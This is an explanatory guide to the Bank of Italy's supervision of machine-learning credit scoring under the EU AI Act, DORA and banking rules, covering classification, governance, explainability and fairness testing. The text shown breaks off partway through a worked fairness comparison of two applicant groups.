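# How the Bank of Italy supervises AI used to assess borrowers' creditworthiness

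## Deciding whether a scoring system is high-risk and who supervises it

A credit score is a number that estimates the risk that an applicant will default (stop repaying). Lenders calculate it from facts such as income, existing debts and past payments, and use it in the creditworthiness assessment, their judgement of whether the applicant is likely to repay. Applicants above the cut-off usually get the loan, while those below it may be refused, offered a smaller loan or asked for a guarantor. Scoring is decades old, but Italian banks and finance companies increasingly use machine learning, in which software fits a model to past loans to find how applicants' data relate to default. The model may combine many variables in ways no loan officer can follow.

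People who are refused credit may be unable to buy a home or the car they need for work. When the refusal comes from a model, they often cannot tell whether the cause was a missed instalment, a wrong database entry or a similarity to other borrowers who defaulted. A faulty model can also affect far more applicants than one careless loan officer, because it repeats its mistake on every application it assesses.

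The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI systems. It classifies the credit scoring of natural persons (individuals, not companies) as high-risk, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. The revised Consumer Credit Directive (CCD2) gives borrowers rights to an explanation and to human review. Italy transposed it through *Decreto legislativo 31 dicembre 2025, n. 212*, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale in January 2026. Banca d'Italia, Italy's central bank and national supervisor of banks and other lenders, helps enforce both. A lender needs to classify its system first, because the classification determines how much of the AI Act it must follow.

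### The test in Annex III, point 5(b)

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 5(b) covers AI systems used to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. On 19 May 2026 the European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The part on Annex III, *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), discusses point 5(b) in detail. Consultation ran until 23 June (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the guidelines are not binding, since only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that national authorities are likely to follow them.

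A lender first determines whether its scoring system is an AI system. Article 3 of the Act defines one as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The inference requirement excludes a program that only applies rules people wrote by hand, such as "refuse if instalments exceed a third of income", but not a model that has learned from past loans which applicants tend to default.

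Next, the system must assess natural persons. The European Commission reads creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to pay for credit or services, and a score as any representation of it, whether a number, a ranking or a label. Evaluating creditworthiness or producing a score is enough, and a system still counts if it only supports a loan officer who makes the final decision on a consumer loan or mortgage. Because point 5(b) refers to natural persons rather than consumers, on the plain wording a score for a sole trader borrowing for the business falls within the AI Act even where consumer credit law does not apply.

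The Commission's draft adds a limit that is not in point 5(b). It excludes systems used only for non-essential services, because the heading of point 5 refers to essential services. Its examples include premium credit cards, margin credit for buying securities, and leisure or travel loans. Few Italian lenders should rely on this exclusion. The provider must prove to the supervisor that the system is used only for non-essential products, and a model that scores both holiday loans and ordinary personal loans is high-risk. A court might also reject the distinction, since a lender refusing a travel loan makes the same judgement about the applicant as it would for an essential loan.

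Several neighbouring tools stay outside on the Commission's reading:

- a system that only sets the price of a loan, even if it uses a credit score as an input (one that scores and prices in a single process is inside);
- a system that values collateral and looks only at the asset;
- a system that monitors existing loans for internal prudential purposes;
- marketing and customer-support tools that play no part in the assessment.

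The monitoring exclusion is narrower than it looks. DLA Piper (2026) identifies the AI Act's overlap with existing rules on banks' models as a key challenge for the sector. One example is the internal ratings that large banks use to calculate capital. Recital 58 of the AI Act keeps systems for calculating capital requirements out of the high-risk class, but EU capital rules also require those ratings to play an essential role in approving credit, so banks often use the same retail model for both purposes. The sensible reading is that its use in lending makes it high-risk. For scores with several purposes, the Commission would limit the compliance check to the high-risk purpose.

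The exception for fraud detection applies only where detecting fraud is the system's main intended use and comes before every other purpose, such as in a tool that looks for forged payslips or altered identity documents. It does not cover anti-money-laundering systems. These are normally outside point 5(b) anyway because they do not assess creditworthiness, but they fall under it if the lender links them to that assessment and intends them to serve it too.

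Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those performing a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A credit score cannot qualify, because the exemption is never available to a system that profiles natural persons. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like a person's economic situation, reliability or behaviour, which fairly describes credit scoring. The Commission applies the same rule to a recruitment tool that gives candidates composite risk scores. A program that only translates or files an applicant's documents has a better claim to the exemption, by analogy with the draft's examples for public benefits. Its provider must document that claim before launch, as recital 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, confirms, and must still register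 the system in an EU database.

The remaining question is whether the lender is a provider or a deployer, which matters because the heavier duties on governance and data fall on providers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name; a deployer uses it. A bank that builds a scoring system for its own use is both. One that licenses a vendor's model is normally only a deployer, but under Article 25 it becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. The roles are less obvious when a bank buys in scores. In one of the Commission's examples, a credit agency runs the system and passes the results to a third party that decides on the loan. The agency is then the deployer, and the system is high-risk even though somebody else uses the score. If the bank feeds that score into its own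 model, it has a second system to classify.

### Four cases

A consumer credit score built by machine learning on payment histories and incomes is clearly high-risk under the Commission's draft, because it makes inferences, assesses and profiles people, and is not intended to detect fraud.

The traditional logistic scorecard is the hard case. Logistic regression estimates the probability of default *p* from an applicant's characteristics *x* by the formula

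log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

where the weights *b* come from past loans. Analysts convert the weights into points, and a clerk could add up the points by hand. In its February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the Commission placed linear and logistic regression among established methods that do not go beyond basic data processing, and so outside the Act. Many lenders would like to stop there. But that passage concerns systems that improve mathematical optimisation, while a scorecard predicts how a particular person will behave, and it learns its weights from data much as a more complex model does. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, has asked for clarification of exactly this exclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in Italian Financial Markets*. The credit section of the May 2026 draft does not supply it: the Commission sorts systems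 there by purpose and never mentions the modelling technique. So a lender can defend treating a plain scorecard as outside the Act, but it should write down its reasons. The defence weakens if machine learning chose the variables or if the scorecard takes another model's output as an input.

A score for a limited company is outside point 5(b), because the company is not a natural person. The distinction is less clear in small-business lending, where banks often look at the owner's personal record or ask for a personal guarantee. A system that also produces an assessment of the owner or guarantor is evaluating a natural person. The lender should therefore check what the system outputs, and about whom, before relying on the borrower's name in the contract.

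Whether a fraud filter is high-risk depends on its main intended use. A tool that flags doctored bank statements falls outside the high-risk category even if its output later informs the credit decision, but the scoring model that receives the flag remains high-risk. A model that in practice predicts who will fail to repay would not qualify for the fraud exemption, even if the lender calls it a fraud model.

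### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the Parliament and the Council adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, which include credit scoring. The change is in Article 1(40), and recital 40 attributes it to delays with technical standards and national authorities. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain both the classification rule and the duties that follow from it. It does not cover the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring, most of which have applied since 2 February 2025.

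Systems already in use get more than a delay. Under Article 111(2) of the AI Act, as Article 1(39) of the new regulation rewrites it, a high-risk system that entered service before 2 December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Recital 39 fixes the relevant moment as the day the first unit of that type and model entered the market or service. Further units of an unchanged system enjoy the same protection. After a significant change the provider must comply in full, including with the conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. (Systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

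So a bank that launches a scoring system in November 2027 and doesn't change it could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. This exemption probably helps less with machine learning models, because lenders refit them regularly as borrowers and the economy change, and neither Article 111 nor recital 39 settles whether refitting on new data is a significant change of design. Adding a new data source or replacing the algorithm very likely is. The exemption best suits static scorecards, which are also the least likely to need it. It applies only to the AI Act, so old and new models alike remain subject to banking, consumer credit and data protection law.

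### Who supervises what

A single scoring model falls under three sets of powers. Responsibility for prudential supervision, which concerns a bank's capital and risk management, depends on the bank's size. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the larger "significant" banks, and the Bank of Italy supervises less significant banks and finance companies. Consumer protection stayed national when the ECB took on its supervisory role in 2014, so the Bank of Italy oversees how even the largest Italian banks treat their customers. It relies mainly on the *Testo unico bancario* (TUB), the consolidated banking law, whose Article 124-bis governs creditworthiness assessment in consumer credit.

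The AI Act adds a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act for a given class of systems. Article 74(6) gives this task to the national financial supervisor when a regulated financial institution provides or uses a high-risk system in direct connection with its financial services. Italy's national AI law, Law 132/2025 of September 2025, follows that rule. Its Article 20 names two general authorities, the digital agency AgID and the cybersecurity agency ACN, but keeps the Bank of Italy and the securities and insurance supervisors as market surveillance authorities in their own sectors.

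| Subject | Significant bank | Less significant bank or finance company |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and risk management | ECB | Bank of Italy |
| Treatment of customers | Bank of Italy | Bank of Italy |
| AI Act, for systems used in lending | Bank of Italy | Bank of Italy |

Under the AI Act, ACN rather than the Bank of Italy would supervise a bank's recruitment software, because it has no direct connection with lending. On the wording of Article 74(6), ACN would also supervise a software vendor that is not itself a regulated financial institution. A bank and the supplier of its credit score may therefore answer to different authorities for the same model. Law 132/2025 left the authorities' inspection and sanctioning powers to legislative decrees, which Article 24 gave the government twelve months to adopt. A lender needs those decrees as well as the law to know what the Bank can demand and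 what penalties it can impose.

The Bank of Italy must report to the ECB any market surveillance findings that matter for prudential supervision. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain a lender's AI Act documentation through the market surveillance authority, which must request it from the lender where necessary. Claudia Buch, the ECB's head of banking supervision, told euro-area finance ministers on 9 November 2026 that AI could transform credit assessment but could also deepen banks' dependence on outside suppliers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, in *Banche*.

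### How much weight the Bank's statements carry

The Bank of Italy has discussed AI in many places, and a lender can easily mistake a remark for a rule. In descending order of legal force, its statements are these:

1. Binding provisions, which the Bank issues under powers in the TUB. Circular 285 of 2013, the main rulebook for banks, is one. Lenders must comply, and the Bank can sanction those that do not.
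2. Communications to the market. These create no new law, but they tell lenders how the Bank expects them to act on existing law, and a request for information may follow. In the Bank of Italy's *Comunicazione al mercato in materia di sicurezza ICT* (2024) the Bank invited firms to assess themselves against DORA, the EU regulation on digital operational resilience. Seven weeks later came the Bank of Italy's *Istruzioni operative relative alle valutazioni previste dalla Comunicazione al mercato* (2025), with a template that banking groups and, with exceptions, individual banks had to fill in.
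3. Speeches by senior officials. Perrazzelli (2024), in *Le interconnessioni tra Intelligenza Artificiale, Cloud e Cyber nel settore finanziario*, spoke as deputy governor and tied AI to the Bank's prudential and customer-protection functions. A speech like this is good evidence of where supervisors will look, but a lender cannot breach it.
4. Staff presentations. Masiani (2024), in *AI e gestione del rischio operativo*, covers AI use cases, risks and regulation on slides which state that they reflect only the author's opinions.
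5. Research papers, whose authors likewise speak for themselves. They can be the most detailed source on how scoring models behave, and they impose nothing.

As of early December 2026, none of the provisions or communications appears to be devoted to AI credit scoring. The nearest recent statement is an October speech by Giuseppe Siani, the head of banking and financial supervision, at a workshop on credit, AI and European regulation. The Bank announced the speech in *Intervento di Giuseppe Siani al workshop "Credito 2026"*. Lenders have to piece together the Bank's position from general rules and from documents in the lower half of the list.

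The OECD surveyed Italian financial firms for a project with the Bank of Italy and published the results in April 2026 as *L'intelligenza artificiale nei mercati finanziari italiani*. Firms named unclear and poorly aligned rules and supervisory expectations as the biggest constraint on using AI. The OECD recommended that Italian and EU authorities publicly clarify their expectations in the short to medium term, for instance through interpretative notes or statements of supervisory expectations. It also warned against very prescriptive guidance and against national requirements stricter than the EU's. This advice isn't binding, but if the Bank follows it, the Bank can explain how existing rules apply to a scoring model and will have little room to write new ones.

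The Bank can act formally on AI, as it did in July 2026 when it published its *Comunicazione al mercato* (2026) on digital operational resilience and advanced AI models. It invited the intermediaries it supervises directly to strengthen their risk management and IT security, and held a seminar on the same theme in Rome on 9 October. The communication belongs in the second tier of the list, well above any speech on credit. But it deals with protecting lenders' computer systems, and does not explain how a bank can tell whether its credit score is high-risk or how to justify a refusal.

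## Setting up governance and controls for the model

The Bank of Italy's most practical outline of what a lender does with a scoring system is a June 2026 presentation by Salvatore Vitiello, one of its supervisors. It sets out five steps: inventory, classification, risk assessment, controls and evidence. The presentation is not binding, but each step corresponds to binding duties. The AI Act's duties for credit scoring start in December 2027, while DORA and the Bank's Circular 285 already apply to banks. Finance companies have their own rulebook, Circular 288. Banks must also make every effort to follow the 2020 guidelines on loan origination from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common standards for bank supervision.

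The board is responsible for all five steps. DORA gives a bank's management body ultimate responsibility for technology risk, and Circular 285 makes it responsible for internal controls. In *From Analysis to Action*, delivered in Rome on 24 April, deputy governor Scotti (2026) likewise said that boards and senior management are responsible for AI and should set the strategy and bring AI risks into existing controls, though she was discussing financial markets rather than loans. Siani's October speech was closer to lending, since the Bank of Italy lists the speech's theme as credit and innovation, market developments and supervision.

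### Inventory

A lender starts by listing every model and AI tool that affects a credit decision. Each entry needs the tool's purpose, the products and customers it covers, its data, its supplier, its current version, the date it entered service and the name of the person responsible for it. The AI Act has no general duty to keep such a list, but DORA has similar requirements. Article 8 requires banks to identify and document their information and technology assets, and Article 28 requires them to keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers.

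Finding all the models can be difficult. *AI nel Credit Risk* (Compagnoni, 2026), by the head of risk management at the cooperative banking group Iccrea, describes lenders adding machine learning to traditional statistical models, which are simple, transparent and use limited data. A scorecard that the board approved years ago might now include a variable that a machine learning component calculates from current-account transactions. If the inventory lists only the scorecard, it omits the part that most needs checking. A supplier may also switch on an AI feature in a routine update. Lenders usually discover that an inventory is incomplete when internal audit finds an unlisted model, or when two departments each think the other owns a model.

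### Classification

For each entry, the lender records whether the system is high-risk, whether the lender is its provider or deployer, and why. The lender must also record whether the system supports a "critical or important function" under DORA, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the bank's performance or its compliance with the law. This second classification determines how strict the supplier contract and exit plan must be. The two classifications are independent. For example, a fraud filter used on every loan application may be critical under DORA but not high-risk under the AI Act, while a pilot that scores a few hundred personal loans may be high-risk but not critical.

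A model's classification can become outdated even if its code hasn't changed. Suppose a bank builds a model to monitor existing loans, and loan officers start consulting it when customers ask to borrow more. The bank is now using the model to assess creditworthiness, but the file still describes it as a monitoring tool. The lender should review the classification whenever the model's purpose changes. It should also do so before any redesign, because a significant change made from December 2027 onward ends the exemption for older systems. Comparing the stated purpose with the screens loan officers use will catch most errors.

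### Risk assessment

Article 9 of the AI Act concerns the risk that a system will harm the health, safety or fundamental rights of the people it affects, whereas banks have long assessed the risk that a model will lose them money. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, update this assessment with what it learns once the system is running, and adopt measures to reduce the risks. It must repeat this process throughout the system's life and test the system against metrics and thresholds that it set beforehand.

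A model that reduces a bank's risk can increase the risk to applicants. When a bank refuses a reliable borrower, it loses the profit on one loan, but the applicant may lose far more. The bank will probably never learn of its mistake, because it cannot observe how a loan it did not make would have turned out. Its loss statistics can therefore look excellent even if the model wrongly refuses many people.

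Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which the deployer carries out before first using the system. This duty mostly falls on public bodies and on private firms that provide public services, but it also covers anyone who deploys a high-risk system for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private lender therefore has to produce one. It must describe:

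- the process in which it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- the categories of people likely to be affected, and the specific harms they face;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the lender will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints.

The lender then notifies the Bank of Italy, as market surveillance authority, of the results. It can reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment and, in similar cases, an earlier assessment, but it must update anything that has changed. A weak assessment repeats the vendor's marketing material, describes the affected group only as "consumers", and leads to no changes in the cut-off, the data or the review process.

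### Controls

The first controls concern data. A developer uses training data to fit the model, validation data to choose between versions and test data to measure how well the final version performs. Article 10 requires all three to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approved, so a model trained on those loans may be unreliable for the kinds of people the bank used to turn away. Under the EBA's guidelines, banks that use automated models are already expected to check the quality of their inputs and to detect and prevent bias.

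Vitiello asks boards to watch three matters. First, human review must be more than a formality. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose reviewers with the competence, training and authority to do so. Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A loan officer who has three minutes per file, sees only the score and must justify every departure from it to a manager will nearly always agree with the model.

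Banks often track how many scores their reviewers override, but a 1% rate could mean that the model is very good or that the reviewers are passive. A better test is to insert files with known errors, such as an income with a missing digit, and count how many the reviewers catch. The bank can also track the loans that reviewers approved despite a poor score. If these perform no worse than other loans, the reviewers are adding information that the model lacks.

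A second concern is outside vendors. Signorini, then the Bank's senior deputy governor, warned in *Artificial intelligence in finance* (2025) that many firms could come to depend on a few suppliers. Scotti added that supplier arrangements which seem inconsequential "can silently propagate risk across the system". Under Circular 285, a bank remains responsible for the functions it outsources. Article 30 of DORA prescribes contract terms with suppliers. For critical functions, these terms include rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and Article 28 requires an exit strategy.

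If a lender buys a score from an outside provider, Article 13 of the AI Act also requires the provider to supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known limits and the oversight it needs. Before signing, the lender should ask for these instructions and for a contract term requiring the provider to announce model changes in advance. A provider that treats its method as a trade secret may refuse to disclose more. If the lender cannot tell what the score measures or when it last changed, it should not use the score, because it cannot meet the EBA's expectation that banks understand the models they rely on.

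Model drift, the third concern, is the loss of accuracy as borrowers and the economy move away from the data on which a model learned. One common early warning is the population stability index, which compares today's applicants with those in the development data:

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *eᵢ*) × ln(*aᵢ* / *eᵢ*)

Here *aᵢ* is the share of current applicants in score band *i*, and *eᵢ* is the share in the development data. Suppose the low, middle and high bands held 20%, 50% and 30% of applicants in the development data and hold 35%, 45% and 20% now. The index is then about 0.13. By industry convention, a value below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift, so this bank should investigate.

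The index shows only that the applicants have changed. The bank must compare predicted with actual defaults to learn whether the predictions are still right, and defaults may take a year or more to appear. If a band with a predicted default rate of 2% has an actual rate of 4%, the model needs recalibrating even if the index hasn't changed. The EBA's guidelines call for regular checks of this kind, along with procedures for overriding the model and escalating problems. For the controls to work, someone must have the authority to withdraw a model that breaches a monitoring threshold month after month.

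Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and DORA separately requires resilience tests. Scotti wants those tests to include AI scenarios, such as compromised training data, inputs designed to fool a model and manipulation of the model itself. In lending, for example, a broker could learn which entries raise a score and coach applicants accordingly. She also favours better reporting of AI incidents, including near misses. She thinks AI mostly intensifies risks that existing technology rules already cover, which is a good reason for a bank to extend its current tests instead of building a separate set.

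### Evidence

The last step is to keep enough records for an outsider to check the other four. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system enters service, covering its design, data, testing and oversight. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, and the provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body before launch, then signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system.

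Keeping records for six months is too short for lending. A bank might refuse an applicant in March, refit its model in June and receive the applicant's complaint in November. To answer, it needs the March version of the model, the data it used, the score, the cut-off on that day and the reviewer's notes. It also needs older predictions to compare with later defaults. A bank that has a policy on human review but no record of a reviewer ever disagreeing with the model has documented little more than its intentions. The best way to rehearse for an inspection is to reconstruct a few past refusals from the records alone.

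### Where banking rules already satisfy the AI Act

In November 2025 the EBA published a comparison of the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring. The EBA found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, but it expected that banks would need some effort to combine the two. For a few duties, the AI Act treats a financial institution as compliant if it follows the governance rules in EU financial services law. For others, it only lets the institution merge the required procedures or files with its existing ones.

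| AI Act duty | What banking rules contribute | What the lender must still add |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Compliance with internal governance rules counts as compliance | Risk management, monitoring after launch and serious-incident reporting |
| Risk management (Article 9) | The bank may merge it with existing procedures | Risks to applicants' fundamental rights |
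| Data governance (Article 10) | EBA guidelines cover data quality and bias | Checks on training, validation and test data |
| Documentation and logs (Articles 11, 12 and 26) | The bank may keep them with its banking records | The content that the AI Act prescribes |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | EBA guidelines call for overrides and escalation | Reviewers with proven competence and authority |
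| Accuracy and security (Article 15) | DORA covers most of the security side | Accuracy measures, and defences against attacks on the model |
| Monitoring by the deployer (Article 26) | Compliance with internal governance rules counts as compliance | Probably suspension and notification if the system poses a risk |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | None; the data protection assessment helps | Nearly all of it |

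The entry on deployer monitoring is uncertain because Article 26(5) covers monitoring, suspension and notification together, then relieves financial institutions of "the monitoring obligation". A bank could argue that the relief covers all three. It is safer to read it as covering only monitoring, since a bank can follow general governance rules without notifying the Bank of Italy that a particular credit score is harming people. Where a provider already has equivalent reporting duties, as banks arguably do under DORA, Article 73(9) limits incident reports under the AI Act to breaches of fundamental rights.

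Finance companies have a weaker claim to any of this relief. It applies to institutions whose governance rules come from EU financial services law, and the AI Act's recitals mention banks and insurers, but much of an Italian finance company's governance framework comes from national law. Until an authority decides whether finance companies qualify, a consumer finance company would be wise to plan for the full quality management system.

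### The ECB's guide covers capital models

The ECB's guide to internal models, revised in July 2025, contains the most specific supervisory expectations on machine learning in banking. It applies to models that banks use, with supervisory permission, to calculate how much capital they need. Its section on machine learning says that models using these techniques should be adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. It also says that the people who develop, validate and audit these models should have the necessary skills.

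Banks can use the second of these expectations as a test. Analysts often measure how well a score ranks borrowers with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. If a complex model raises the coefficient from 0.55 to 0.56 on new data, the bank should ask whether the gain is worth the extra work of explaining, validating and monitoring the model. It may be worth it for a very large portfolio, but the bank has to do the calculation to find out.

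Finance companies, and banks that calculate their capital with the standard regulatory weights, can use a machine learning score to approve loans without meeting the guide. A bank that uses one retail model for both capital and lending has to meet both the ECB's expectations and the AI Act. It also needs the supervisor's permission for material changes to the model, which constrains refitting. Smaller lenders can still use the guide as a benchmark, but they should not describe it as an obligation.

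### How ready lenders are

In a speech in Durban in July 2025, Signorini gave the most relevant figure, which covers the use of AI and big data to assess creditworthiness. The OECD survey and the Bank's biennial FinTech survey cover AI more generally. The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) and a survey by ABI Lab (2026), the Italian banking association's research centre, provide context.

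| Source | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signorini | Speech of July 2025, with no survey date | Significant banks; number not given | Use of AI and big data to assess creditworthiness | About three-quarters, and another 10% with projects |
| OECD | Second quarter of 2025 | 450 responses across market segments; result for banks only | Use of AI | 59% |
| Bank of Italy FinTech survey | 2024 | Banks and other intermediaries | Dedicated AI governance; average AI skills | 33%; 1.6 out of 5 |
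| EBA | September 2025 | EU banks | Deployment of AI | 92%, with the other 8% piloting or discussing it |
| ABI Lab | March 2026 | 20 Italian banks | Top ten priorities for technology investment and for research, from a list of 40 | AI the most frequent category in both |

The figures seem to show more banks using AI for creditworthiness than using it at all, largely because they cover different groups of banks. Signorini's figure covers only the largest banks. Italy has roughly a dozen such groups, so three-quarters is about nine of them. The OECD's 59% comes from banks of all kinds that answered its survey. Every bank in the EBA's figures has at least discussed AI, which suggests that the figures cover large banks or use a broad definition.

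The questions differ as well. "AI and big data" is broader than machine learning, and a bank that runs one pilot may count as a user alongside a bank that scores every applicant. Assessing creditworthiness also includes assessing companies, which the high-risk rules do not cover, and Signorini's examples of the benefits concern businesses with short credit histories. His figure therefore cannot show how many banks have a high-risk system. In April 2026 Nicoletti Altimari of the Bank of Italy said that AI was still used mainly for internal processes but was expanding to core activities such as credit assessment.

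Investment in AI is growing faster than its governance. Signorini reported that Italian intermediaries' investment in AI projects had more than quadrupled in two years, led by generative AI, which produces text and images. Little of that investment may have gone into credit scores. While 33% have dedicated AI governance, the other two-thirds are not necessarily using AI without controls. Some may use no AI, and others may manage it through their ordinary risk functions, which the law largely allows. The skills figure is more worrying. A lender can get a policy from a consultant, but reviewers who do not understand a score cannot challenge it, and a board that does not understand it cannot tell whether the reviewers are challenging it. Scotti called skills a common bottleneck and said that smaller firms and new entrants often face the greatest constraints, although they too will have to staff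 the reviews.

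## Testing whether the score can be explained and is fair

Reviewers see only one file at a time, even when they understand the score, so someone else has to check whether the model refuses good borrowers more often in some groups than in others. The Bank of Italy's fullest study of how lenders explain their scores and test them for bias is Occasional Paper 721, *Intelligenza artificiale nel credit scoring*, by Bonaccorsi di Patti, Calabresi and colleagues (2022). Twelve people from the Bank's research, supervision, customer protection and IT departments wrote it. Like the Bank's other research papers, it is not binding, and it describes the market of four years ago.

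### What ten lenders did in 2022

The team sent questionnaires to ten lenders, banks and non-banks of different sizes, and then met with each one. It chose lenders that it believed were already developing, testing or using machine learning in credit, so the results describe early adopters. The ten reported 38 models, of which 61% were in use. Two-thirds of the models were for business customers. Of the models for granting loans, half were for retail customers, and only five of those were in use. The paper therefore has little evidence on the consumer lending that the AI Act now regulates.

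About 90% of the models combined decision trees. A single tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the applicant has missed a payment, and ends in a prediction. A random forest averages many trees, each trained on part of the data, while gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to reduce the errors of the earlier ones. Only two lenders used neural networks.

The models used four data sources on average, mostly financial. Half the lenders used current-account transactions, and two were experimenting with data from the web or social media. Some retail models used spending on culture, charity or medical care, which the lenders regarded as ordinary financial data. CCD2 now bars lenders from using health data, other sensitive categories of data, or data from social networks in consumer creditworthiness assessments, so a variable for medical spending would be hard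 to defend.

The lenders had done little about discrimination. They had adopted or planned to adopt a definition of fairness for 46% of the models and 61% of the retail ones. In every case the definition was "fairness through unawareness", which means deleting sensitive attributes such as sex from the data. One lender periodically checked whether its model was fair. None reported adjusting the models it used for lending or monitoring to correct for bias in past lending decisions. The lenders thought the risk was remote because analysts usually made the final decision and nobody had built a discriminatory assumption into the model. These reasons are unconvincing, because an analyst who reads one file cannot see a pattern across thousands, and a model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it.

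Since then, large banks have widely adopted AI for assessing creditworthiness, and the AI Act, still a draft in 2022, has become law. Evidence on how lenders explain their models has improved only a little. A 2025 survey for the OECD's *AI in the Italian financial sector* covered all uses of AI in finance. Of the 81 firms that answered its question on explainability, 49% built it in at the design stage, a category that includes careful prompting of chatbots. This result is therefore not comparable with the 2022 finding that none of the ten lenders had used techniques for building inherently explainable models. No later survey seems to have repeated the 2022 questions on fairness.

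### Readable models and explanations computed afterwards

Explainability is how well people can understand why a model gave a particular result. A lender can make results explainable by using a model simple enough to understand directly, or by applying a second method to a complex model to estimate what drove its output.

A logistic scorecard is readable, because it only adds up contributions to the log-odds of default, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Take an invented applicant at a lender that refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default exceeds 10%:

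| Item | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.9 |
| High instalments relative to income | +0.9 |
| One late payment | +0.6 |
| Long employment | −0.3 |
| Total | −1.7 |

The total converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + *e*^1.7), or 15.4%, and the lender refuses the loan. Without the late payment, the total would be −2.3 and the probability 9.1%, so the lender would approve it. The instalments contributed most to the refusal. Removing that item instead would reduce the probability to 6.9%, so lower instalments would also have been enough for approval. A reviewer can check this arithmetic with a calculator, and can also notice if the late payment was a database error.

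A model with hundreds of trees has no such table. In 2022 the lenders applied after-the-fact explanations to 92% of their models, and 71% of those used Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In a credit model the "players" are the applicant's characteristics. The method adds them to the prediction one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one moves the result. For characteristic *i* out of *n*, the value is

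φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *S* runs over every set of the other characteristics and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when the model knows only that set. Starting from the baseline above, the scorecard's Shapley values are simply its contributions, because the order makes no difference.

In a tree model, the order often matters. Suppose such a model also gives the applicant 15.4%, but treats high instalments and a late payment as overlapping signs of trouble. Alone, the instalments add 1.2 and the late payment adds 0.9, but together they add only 1.5. If the instalments come first, they contribute 1.2 and the late payment 0.3. If the late payment comes first, it contributes 0.9 and the instalments 0.6. The average contribution is 0.9 for the instalments and 0.6 for the late payment, the same as in the scorecard.

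Yet the two models would treat the applicant differently if a correction removed the late payment. The tree model's total would be −2.9 + 1.2 − 0.3 = −2.0, or 11.9%, and the lender would still refuse. An employee who told the applicant that the late payment had made the difference would be right only about the scorecard, even though the explanation was the same for both models. The lender has to change the input and run the model again to find out what would change the decision.

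Shapley values have other weaknesses. They depend on the reference group against which the software compares the applicant. They can also split an effect among closely related variables, so that income, rent and postcode each look unimportant even though together they determine the outcome. Many implementations test combinations of values that no real applicant has, such as an age of 22 and twenty years of employment.

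Two of the alternatives have narrower uses. Feature importance, which the lenders applied to 39% of the explained models, ranks variables across the whole model, so it cannot explain an individual refusal. LIME, which they applied to 6% of them, slightly varies an applicant's data to see how the score changes. More than half the firms in the OECD's survey relied on a single type of method. A lender that uses Shapley values should at least compare them with reruns of the model, and check that the values stay similar when it refits the model on slightly different data.

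No explanation method shows that a late payment causes default. Bonaccorsi di Patti and colleagues warn analysts against treating a variable's weight as evidence that the variable causes default, and the warning applies to scorecards too.

The argument for accepting these problems is that the models are more accurate. The same paper cites a review in which advanced machine learning mostly improved default prediction by 2 to 10 percentage points over traditional models. The ten lenders also reported gains, but measured them in different ways. In its *Policy considerations*, the OECD finds no single correct approach to explainability and advises Italian authorities to promote it in proportion to what is at stake. The stakes in a consumer loan are high enough for a lender to use the test the ECB applies to capital models and ask whether the gain over a good scorecard justifies the complexity.

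### Comparing two groups

A readable model can still be unfair. Suppose a lender assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and, unlike any real lender, knows who would repay:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 800 | 700 |
| Approved | 720 | 540 |
| Approved and repay | 684 | 511 |
| Default rate on approved loans | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Good borrowers refused | 116 of 800 (14.5%) | 189 of 700 (27%) |
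| Share of refused applicants who would have repaid | 41.4% | 41.1% |

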